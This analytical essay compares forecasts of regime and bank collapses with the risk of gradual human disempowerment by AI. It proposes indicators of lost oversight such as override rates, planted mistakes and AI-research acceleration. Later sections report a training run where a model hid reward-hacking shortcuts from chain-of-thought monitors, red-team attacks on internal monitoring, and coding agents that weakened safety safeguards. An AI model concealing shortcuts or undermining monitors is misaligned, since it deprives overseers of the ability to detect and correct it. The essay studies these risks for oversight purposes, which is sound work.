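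This explanation fits both the missed collapses and the false alarms, but it is easy to misuse because a historian can nearly always find someone whose decision mattered. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, could also have chosen differently. The explanation is useful in a forecast only if the forecaster asks, before the outcome is known, how many people could change it by changing their minds and what they would lose by doing so.

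Banks are easier to forecast than regimes partly because there are more comparable cases, and comparing cases also suggests why forecasts of North Korea's collapse were wrong. A better-than-even chance of collapse within five years means a risk of about 13% a year. The base rate of instability is about 2% a year, or about 9% over five years. To get from 9% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about ten times as common among countries on the verge of collapse as among others. The famine was probably weaker evidence than that, since the Soviet Union in 1932–33 and China in 1959–61 had worse famines and neither regime fell.

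Some panelists compared North Korea to East Germany. But the Eastern European regimes had fallen together, after Moscow stopped supporting them, so they were closer to one case than to half a dozen. The Communist parties of China, Vietnam, Laos and Cuba were still in power in 1997. Still, analysts correctly forecast Yugoslavia's breakup with hardly any comparable cases to learn from, so a good forecast is possible even when cases are scarce.

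Hidden opinions explain why forecasters missed some collapses, especially in Iran and East Germany, but they don't help forecasters avoid false alarms. Chang used the same idea to predict a revolution that did not come. Anyone predicting a dictatorship's fall can claim that people secretly hate the government, and the claim is equally hard to check in every dictatorship.

Forecasters who missed a collapse did not necessarily need more information. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of signals, or clues to what Japan would do, before the surprise attack of December 1941. But they also had a great deal of noise, meaning clues that pointed to other targets or to nothing at all, and the two became easy to tell apart only after the attack. The false alarms illustrate the same problem. If North Korea had collapsed in 1998,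 historians would now list the famine among the obvious signals.

Naming gates in advance has a better record. It sharpened the warnings about Moscow in August 1991 and Kabul in 2021, and it could have ended a false alarm about China early. Chang had in effect named two gates, entry into the World Trade Organization and the change of leaders, and by the end of 2002 China had passed both without a crisis. A forecaster who had committed to lowering their risk estimate at that point would have abandoned the 2011 date almost nine years before it arrived. These are only three cases, and in the China case nobody used the method.

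Dissent does not distinguish the successful forecasts from the failed ones. Helgerson's dissent on Gorbachev in 1989 was better than the text the other agencies agreed on, and so was the Kabul embassy's cable in 2021. But the accurate estimate on Yugoslavia was unanimous, and on North Korea the optimistic minority was right. Decision-makers benefit from seeing the range of views, but they cannot assume that the most pessimistic analyst is right.

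Treverton and Miles report that the first draft of the Yugoslav estimate predicted that the country would muddle through, because its people, and especially the army's officers, would not allow an outcome as dark as collapse. Marten van Heuven, who had commissioned the estimate and had just been to Belgrade, found this unpersuasive and gave the job to a new drafter. Yet similar reasoning would have been right about North Korea and the euro, where outsiders dreaded a collapse enough to pay to prevent it.

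This suggests another explanation: whether anyone was able and willing to support the institution. North Korea and Greece kept their supporters. The governments in Kabul and Damascus lost much of their support shortly before they fell, and forecasters were slow to see what that meant. China is an exception because it needed no rescuer. The idea is promising because outsiders can often observe a supporter's money, troops and stated intentions. But like the rule that Brownlee and colleagues proposed for the Arab uprisings, it comes from cases whose outcomes are already known.

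### Why the errors keep coming back

Betts (1978) argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgements are uncertain and reforms decay. He also argues that the usual remedies often create new problems. Worst-case analysis, one such remedy, might have helped analysts foresee the collapses in Iran and Kabul, but it would also have produced more false alarms like those about North Korea. Statistical models face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

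Analysts also seem to overcorrect for their last mistake, as they did after the early false alarms about the Shah. According to NK News, the Soviet collapse gave rise to the school of scholars who kept predicting North Korea's. A CIA review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, supports its argument against judging agencies by a standard of "zero defects". That seems fair, but forecasters still need to track how often they are right and wrong.

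Betts puts most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. That describes Yugoslavia well but fits most of the other cases less well, because analysts seldom gave leaders a correct date. Betts was writing mainly about war and surprise attack, where an enemy usually has a plan before it strikes, whereas many regimes fall without anyone planning it.

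### How little ten cases can prove

An explanation that has nothing to do with the outcomes, and that matches each case with a probability of one half, will still match at least eight of the ten cases about 5% of the time. If someone tries seven such explanations, as above, the chance that at least one does this well is about one in three.

The ten cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, and anyone judging whether an explanation fits already knows how each case ended. The cases also influenced one another. The Soviet collapse inspired the forecasts about North Korea, and North Korea's rulers learned from it what to avoid. The evidence for the role of gates and of a few people's choices is therefore suggestive at best. The evidence from banks is much stronger because it covers thousands of failures.

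Some of the labels could also be wrong. Eberstadt points out that a state can come close to collapse without outsiders noticing, as the Ottoman Empire may have done. On 18 March 1915 a British and French fleet tried to force its way through the Dardanelles to Constantinople. Mines sank several ships, and the fleet withdrew and did not try again. According to the accounts Eberstadt relies on, the government was preparing to leave the capital, and two of the main forts had 17 and 10 armour-piercing shells left. Later historians have questioned whether the defenders were so short of ammunition. If they were, the empire may have been days from losing its capital, though it lasted until 1922.

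Eberstadt asks whether North Korea also narrowly escaped collapse in the 1990s. If it did, the CIA's panelists may have judged the risk about right, and the regime was lucky. If it was never close to falling, they were badly wrong. Eberstadt thinks nobody can tell which until the archives in Pyongyang open.

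## Gradual disempowerment by AI and how far the comparison with collapse holds

Historians roughly agree on what an Ottoman collapse in 1915 would have looked like, so they can argue about how close the empire came to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence to AI in which markets, courts and governments might keep working throughout. Lessons from past collapses apply to this process only to the extent that the two are alike.

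### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states provide as much of what people want as they do. One is deliberate control, since people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The more important reason, they think, is that these systems can't run without people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so a company that ignored human skills and tastes would soon fail. A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve as soldiers and police. Ideas have needed people too, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

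AI could end this dependence even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge of decisions will lose business to companies that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from rival governments. Students and employers will stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which speeds up that replacement. Deliberate control also weakens, because a strike puts little pressure on employers or governments that no longer need the workers.

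The security forces are the clearest example. Rulers fell in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011 and in Bangladesh in 2024 partly because soldiers would not fight for them. A ruler with automated police and weapons would have less to fear from soldiers refusing to fight. Some of the collapses that forecasters missed were therefore cases of people successfully controlling a state, and if such collapses became rarer, the reason might be that rulers needed people less.

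The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets more of its income from sources such as oil than from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can ignore their citizens, and Brownlee and colleagues linked oil wealth to the survival of Arab rulers. But scholars dispute how much oil matters. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as their resource income grew, and Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they are only a partial test of the argument.

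Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state tried to protect people from the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and persuasion, so that people's loss of economic influence led to a loss of political and cultural influence. At first people might be richer than ever but make fewer of the decisions. Later they might struggle to afford land, energy or food in an economy that mostly served AI systems.

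The argument is convincing about incentives, but less so in its claim that votes and laws give little protection by themselves. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. This is only partly reassuring, because retired people also have the support of workers, whom the economy does need and who have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also explain how the loss could happen without estimating how likely it is.

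### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a slow build-up but expects it to end in sudden collapse. In this scenario, AI causes many harms that a society could survive one at a time, such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. Together these harms weaken the institutions that would normally repair the damage. A modest shock then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation does not recover.

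This is the familiar pattern of fundamentals and a trigger, so methods for forecasting collapse suit it better than they suit the account by Kulveit and colleagues. If Kasirzadeh is right, institutions should cope less and less well with shocks as the harms accumulate, whereas under Kulveit and colleagues' account they may run more smoothly than before.

Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the critical threshold for later work. Until someone sets it, the hypothesis has the same weakness as the long-range warnings about the Soviet Union, because its supporters can say that any society still standing has not yet reached the threshold.

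### The knowledge trap

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, derive an exact tipping point for the loss of people's shared knowledge. In their mathematical model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study a case learn about it and also add a little to everyone's general knowledge, but nobody rewards them for that contribution. AI supplies only specific advice. As the advice gets more accurate, people study less, so less new general knowledge accumulates.

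General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is the current stock, E the combined effort of everyone who shares it, λ the amount that each unit of effort adds, and Σ² a measure of how fast the world changes, the next period's stock is

1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + λE)).

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X^(ε/2). Suppose people are making just enough effort and the stock then halves.

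| Elasticity of effort | Effort needed, compared with before | Effort people make | What happens to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | It recovers |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | Borderline |
| 6 | 25% | 12.5% | It keeps falling |

When the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge has a tipping point. If knowledge starts below that point, it dwindles to nothing; otherwise it settles at a high level. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. If AI becomes more accurate still, knowledge collapses whatever its starting level.

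When the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap. More accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but gradually, and knowledge would recover if AI advice became less accurate.

An elasticity of 4 is high, since most estimates of how hours of paid work respond to wages are below 1. Learning may respond much more because asking an AI is easy, but nobody seems to have measured it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turn to AI. Activity has also fallen on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. These declines are compatible with either version of the model.

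If there is a trap, the most beneficial accuracy of AI is close to the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, which leaves little margin for error. In a society that pools its knowledge extremely well, the first is 1/α of the second, where α measures how steeply the difficulty of effort rises. A trap requires α to be below 1.25, so the most beneficial accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses.

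The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AI already helps scientists design proteins. When Acemoglu and colleagues assume instead that AI generates some general knowledge, some remains after a collapse. The outcome is less bleak, but people would still rely on AI for knowledge they no longer produced themselves.

### A tipping point or only a slope

Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as a question for research. Losses can reinforce one another without there being a tipping point. Suppose that each point of influence people lose in one part of society makes them lose k points elsewhere, and that those losses lead to further losses at the same rate. A first loss of one point then grows to a total of 1/(1 − k), which is 2 points if k is 0.5 and 10 points if k is 0.9. The loss grows without limit only if k reaches 1, and nobody has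 measured anything like k.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives reasons to think it is lower than the gradual accounts imply. Jedlička objects that these accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would not resist their own decline. Workers threatened by machines have resisted before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt the data that companies use for training. The workers at risk this time are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

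Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the process could branch, reverse or jump. Anticipation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". The euro crisis is some evidence that expectations can change an outcome.

The objection is fair, but the history is less encouraging than Jedlička suggests. The machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, as Jedlička concedes, and the machines spread anyway. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when their strike won limits on the use of AI, but they won because the studios needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace those who resist, and AI-equipped police to stop unrest before it grows. Resistance probably slows the process now. The two sides disagree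 about whether it would still work once employers and governments needed people much less.

A gradual decline could also do great harm without a tipping point. A country that stopped training judges for twenty years could in principle start again, but each year of delay would make it harder, and no single year would be the last chance. Critical slowing down would be of little use as a warning here, because the theory behind it assumes an approaching tipping point.

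### Where the comparison fails

Gradual disempowerment may never produce an event that forecasts could be checked against, and economic figures could be misleading. In one simple projection that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so a decade of rising wages would not be evidence of safety. Influence is also harder to observe than failure, because knowing whether voters still control a government requires knowing what the government would have done if they had wanted something else.

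Forecasters also lack a base rate, because humanity has never lost control to machines. That record is weak evidence about AI, since no earlier machine could replace human thought in general. Other possible reference classes are poor matches because they involve people losing influence to other people. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite a strong starting position, and the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways flourishing but have little influence over the states around them.

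Without a base rate, estimates vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result at 50%, with most of the risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by any route by 2100 at less than 0.5%.

People watching for lost control may also depend on the AI they are watching. CIA analysts had sources other than *Pravda* and could interpret it without Soviet advisers. An official who wants to know whether AI has too much influence may soon need AI to interpret the evidence. AI could also change what people want, so public satisfaction might mean either that institutions were serving people well or that people's wishes had shifted to suit the institutions. Kulveit and colleagues accept that there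 is often no outside standard for measuring these systems.

Jedlička's point about different speeds offers a partial remedy. If some countries adopt AI much later than others, researchers could use the late adopters as a comparison group, much as Goldstone and colleagues used countries that had stayed stable. But this would work only for a while if Kulveit and colleagues are right that competition will push every country in the same direction.

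### Where it holds

Fragility can build up unseen in both institutional collapse and gradual disempowerment by AI. In the version of the knowledge model without a trap, each person understands their own situation better as AI improves, even while the general knowledge that everyone relies on shrinks. A hospital could make better diagnoses every year while fewer of its doctors could manage if the AI failed. Observers similarly overestimated Assad's army, which looked strong as long as Russia and Iran were doing much of the fighting.

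Reversing course also becomes harder over time. Silicon Valley Bank could have sold its bonds at little loss in 2021, but not after interest rates rose. Limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and the incentive to evade the limits grows with those benefits. Countries that limited AI might also lose power to countries that did not. In the knowledge model with a trap, making AI less accurate lowers the tipping point, so a restriction that would save general knowledge now could come too late once the stock of knowledge had fallen further. The main difference is speed, since a bank run forces a decision within hours, while a gradual loss of human control may never force one.

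Finally, pressure can hide the signals that observers rely on. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

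The table shows what this means if the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts.

| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of shortcut-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Someone who counted only mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

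This resembles preference falsification, but only partly. Citizens who keep quiet know what they think and are afraid to say it, whereas training in the Google run made certain words less likely, and the figures give no evidence that the model held a secret view or meant to deceive anyone. Google's researchers could also find the unmentioned shortcuts in the model's solutions, while nobody could check what a resident of Leipzig privately thought in 1989. The Google run also has no counterpart to the cascade that, in Kuran's theory, turns hidden opinions into sudden revolt.

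The two cases are still alike in that penalizing a signal makes it less reliable. Companies might likewise report less about how many decisions they had handed to AI if regulators fined them for high numbers.

### Democratic backsliding

A democracy slowly weakened by its own elected leaders is probably a closer comparison to gradual disempowerment than any sudden collapse. Nancy Bermeo pointed out in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that open coups had become rarer, while more elected leaders were dismantling the checks on their power one at a time, often legally. Elections and courts continue, and usually no single law marks the end of democracy. Goldstone and colleagues' definition of instability leaves out much of this because it requires a large fall within three years.

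Researchers can disagree for years about whether a gradual decline has happened. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary rewrote the constitution and the electoral law soon after taking office in 2010. By 2020 V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate countries, no longer counted Hungary as a democracy. Hungary still had the top score for 2018 on Polity, the 21-point scale that Goldstone and colleagues used.

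Researchers also disagree about whether democracy is declining worldwide. V-Dem's ratings show a decline, but in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of one over the previous decade in facts that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They suggested that V-Dem's experts might have become gloomier. V-Dem researchers replied that their checks showed no such drift, and that simple counts can miss subtle methods of undermining democracy. For instance, a leader who controls the main television channels can win an election in which the votes are counted honestly. Both criticisms have some merit, so people tracking disempowerment should expect their objective measures to lag and their experts to disagree.

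Democratic backsliding has at least been reversed before. Marina Nord and colleagues at V-Dem reported in 2025 that about half of all episodes since 1900 had later been reversed, and nearly three-quarters of those in the past thirty years. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr objected in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that most recent recoveries had been short-lived.

Poland shows why recovery is hard. The Law and Justice party lost its majority in October 2023 after eight years in power, but judges whose appointments the party's opponents considered unlawful stayed in their posts, and presidents allied with the party blocked many of the new government's reforms. Voters could still remove the Law and Justice government, which needed people to count the votes and police who would accept the result. If AI took over more of the vote counting and policing, the share of past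 declines that reversed would overstate the chance of recovery.

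## Warning signs of lost human control: what to measure and when to act

An indicator of human control has to show whether people could still change an outcome if they wanted to, as Poland's voters did in 2023. Many proposed indicators instead track how much work AI does, which is easier to measure.

### How much AI does

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Economists could track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of workers and other capital, along with how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Researchers could estimate how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and follow AI's part in lawmaking, legal work and propaganda. They could also track how complex legislation is, because people can't easily control laws they don't understand.

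Heavy use of AI does not by itself show disempowerment. The online essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that a programmer who has AI write all of their code may simply be getting more done. Accountants handed most of their arithmetic to spreadsheets, but people still ran the company. The essay suggests interviewing people about how they use AI and asking whether they can predict what a system will do. People who can operate a system but can't predict what it will do have little useful power over the outcome.

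Adoption figures are still worth collecting, because AI usually has to enter a job before it can take over the decisions. They could give years of warning, but they would also rise during many harmless changes.

### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, tried to measure decisions directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They start from decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

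In the model, people can lose influence in three ways. An institution can remove them from decisions, give AI systems a say, or let AI choose which options people see.

In a committee of nine people that needs five votes to decide anything, any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace members. The last column assumes that the AI members always vote together, as copies of one model might, and that each person is equally likely to vote either way.

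| AI members | Minimal coalitions made up only of people | Chance that the AI members' votes settle the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | – |
| 1 | 56 | 27% |
| 2 | 21 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 78% |
| 4 | 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

A single AI member removes 70 of the 126 all-human coalitions, but any five of the remaining eight people can still win, so the steep early fall could cause a false alarm. With four AI members, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they must all agree to be sure of winning. Four people who always voted together would have the same power as the four AI members, so the last column measures how concentrated the votes are. Concentration matters for AI because many institutions may buy the same model.

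The minimal coalitions stay at five members throughout, so measuring their size would detect nothing here. The size would change if the institution removed people without replacing them. A committee of five that decides by three votes has ten minimal coalitions of three.

Counting coalitions also misses AI that has no vote but sets the agenda. Suppose all nine members are people and must choose among options A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. In votes between two options, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time by six votes to three. An AI assistant that schedules the votes can therefore make any of the three options win. For A to win, it puts B against C first and then the winner, B, against A. The coalition count doesn't detect this influence because all 126 coalitions still consist only of people.

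Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) calls this kind of influence practically invisible, because people never learn about the options that AI left out. A committee could sometimes have its own staff list the options without AI and compare that list with the AI's, provided the staff still knew the subject well enough.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Nothing can then happen unless all its members agree. A human dictator fits this description, as does a jury that must be unanimous, so the end state indicates a loss of human control only if the coalition consists of AI systems. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover in that case. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive.

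The end state has no predicted date. To know how fast a real ministry or company is approaching it, someone would have to spend years recording who takes part in its decisions, and much of the influence on those decisions is informal and so hard to record. Boudreaux and colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### Whether the overseers are checking

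Boudreaux suggests watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one AI system handles. Override rates are probably the easiest of these to collect and to misread. The table assumes that a reviewer overrides the AI only after noticing a mistake.

| | AI recommendations that are wrong | Mistakes the reviewer notices | Override rate | Wrong decisions that go through |
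|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| The AI gets better | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| The reviewer stops paying attention | 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

The override rate falls by the same amount whether the AI improves or the reviewer starts rubber-stamping. To tell these apart, testers can plant mistakes that a careful reviewer should catch. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The reviewer in the last row would catch only 16% of the planted mistakes.

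A commenter on the online essay liked this idea but pointed out that testers will mostly plant the kinds of mistakes they expect. The test also doesn't cover reasons oversight fails after someone has noticed a problem, such as fear of legal liability or a slow response.

The time officers spend on each case may give earlier warning. An officer who reviews 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, while one who reviews 400 has 72 seconds. A fall in time per case is a reason to plant some mistakes and see whether officers catch them, but it doesn't prove that checking has stopped, because better software can make quick reviews safe.

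AI companies face a version of this problem when they use AI to develop more AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for it, several of which concern the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. One metric is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. Another is how often, in tests, the company's monitoring catches an AI system that has been told to sabotage experiments. Chan and colleagues note that such tests don't show whether an AI would try sabotage without being told to.

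Outsiders have already run tests of this kind. According to the *Updates* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in a test reported in March 2026. A similar test at OpenAI followed in October. Both tests found new vulnerabilities.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. An agency could switch off its AI for a day each year and record how much of the work its staff completed. This would directly measure the ability to recover, whereas critical slowing down has to be inferred from hundreds of readings. However, a one-day drill would disrupt the service and provide little evidence of whether people could manage for a year.

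### Readings from late 2026

The most detailed current figures concern AI companies' own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has recently been improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. On Anthropic's main index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

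A company can do research faster under firm human direction, so none of this shows that people at Anthropic are losing control. But if AI doubles the amount of work and the number of reviewers stays the same, each piece gets half the attention. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research depend heavily on what is counted. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, but Kwa (2026) explains that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic staff put the help they get from AI at about twelvefold. Staff impressions are weak evidence,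 and METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey. These figures can still be compatible, because research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't supply.

People outside the company would have seen little of this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. It surprised even specialists such as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

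AI abilities are also getting harder to measure, according to another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). They rate models by how long skilled people need for the tasks that the models complete half the time. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and this figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, it would reach about 270 hours, and a human tester would need nearly seven working weeks to attempt one task.

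Models still did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So people can still contribute something that AI can't, though their managers may not let them.

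AI use can also make a measurement unreliable. An experiment in early 2025 found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. When METR (2026) repeated it, some developers were running several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task had taken. Lower pay had also changed who took part. METR thinks AI now does more for developers' speed than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

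OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them.

| Estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

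OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If agents succeeded at 70% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, increasing the share of routine tasks from 6% to 52% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely, and researchers may instead have assigned harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

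The figures measure what agents can finish, not who decides what they should do. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. That claim is more relevant to human control, but it is the company's description of itself and gives no number that outsiders could track from year to year. A survey in the November report gives a better hint of how much researchers depend on agents. The median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents.

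OpenAI disclosed in a report of 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. One case can't show how common such actions are. But people can't correct an action they don't know about, so it is worth tracking how long such actions take to discover. An average would understate the delay, because it leaves out actions nobody has discovered yet.

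### Comparing the indicators

There are no past cases of lost human control over AI, so nobody can calculate how often these indicators would give a correct warning. The ratings below are judgements.

| Indicator | Lead time | False alarms | How to game it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of income or content | Years | Very many | Redefine what counts as AI's work | Partly |
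| Coalition composition | Years, but none for agenda control | Some, especially early on | Keep people as figureheads | In public bodies, sometimes |
| Override rate | Uncertain | Many | Override trivial recommendations | Rarely |
| Time to decide | Probably months or more | Many | Record review time that nobody used | Rarely |
| Planted mistakes | Probably months or more | Few | Tip off the reviewers | Only if the testers publish |
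| Actions allowed without approval | Possibly years | Many | Approve actions in bulk | Rarely |
| Speed of AI research | Months | Some | Choose a favourable benchmark | Partly |
| Research tasks done unaided | Months to years | Many | Change which tasks agents get | When companies publish |
| Time to detect unintended actions | Short | Few | Look less hard | After disclosure |
| A day without AI | Possibly years | Some | Prepare specially for the day | If the organisation allows it |

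Planted mistakes and a day without AI seem the most informative measures, because they test what people can still do. Their results are also among the least available to the public. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined into industry averages. That would protect trade secrets, but an average could hide a failure of oversight at one company.

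### Turning an indicator into a gate

A threshold is useful only if someone will act on it. Officials had an accurate warning about Yugoslavia but no plan for using it. A threshold for lost human control therefore needs to specify what is measured, what level triggers action, which independent party checks the measurement, and what response has been agreed in advance.

Anthropic's safety policy contains something close to the first two. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup.

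Recent assessments show how much room this leaves for disagreement. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its work "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use that July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thought the company had already passed it.

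These answers could differ without anyone being dishonest. If the interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 is treated as a range of likely values, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A company that counts expected as well as observed progress can act earlier. This matters because METR's assessment took 11 weeks, enough time for the length of tasks that models can handle to grow by about 60%. But outsiders can check an expectation only if they can see the evidence behind it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

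A gate based on planted mistakes would be easier to check. For example, a benefits agency might have 100 offices where staff review AI recommendations to stop people's payments. Every three months, the national auditor would add 50 wrong recommendations to each office's work and withdraw any missed ones before they affected a real claimant. An office that caught fewer than 35 would take a second test. If it failed again, the agency would have to cut the staff's caseload and recheck their recent decisions.

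| | Staff really catch 80% | Staff really catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing one test | 3% | 90% |
| Chance of failing two tests in a row | 0.1% | 82% |

Suppose staff in two of the 100 offices now catch only 60%, while the rest still catch 80%. The first test flags about five offices, and 37% of those warnings are correct. After the second test, about 95% are correct. For forecasters of political instability, the figure was about 7%, partly because they cannot rerun a country's year to check whether a warning was a fluke. The auditor also learns the false-alarm rate without waiting for a collapse.

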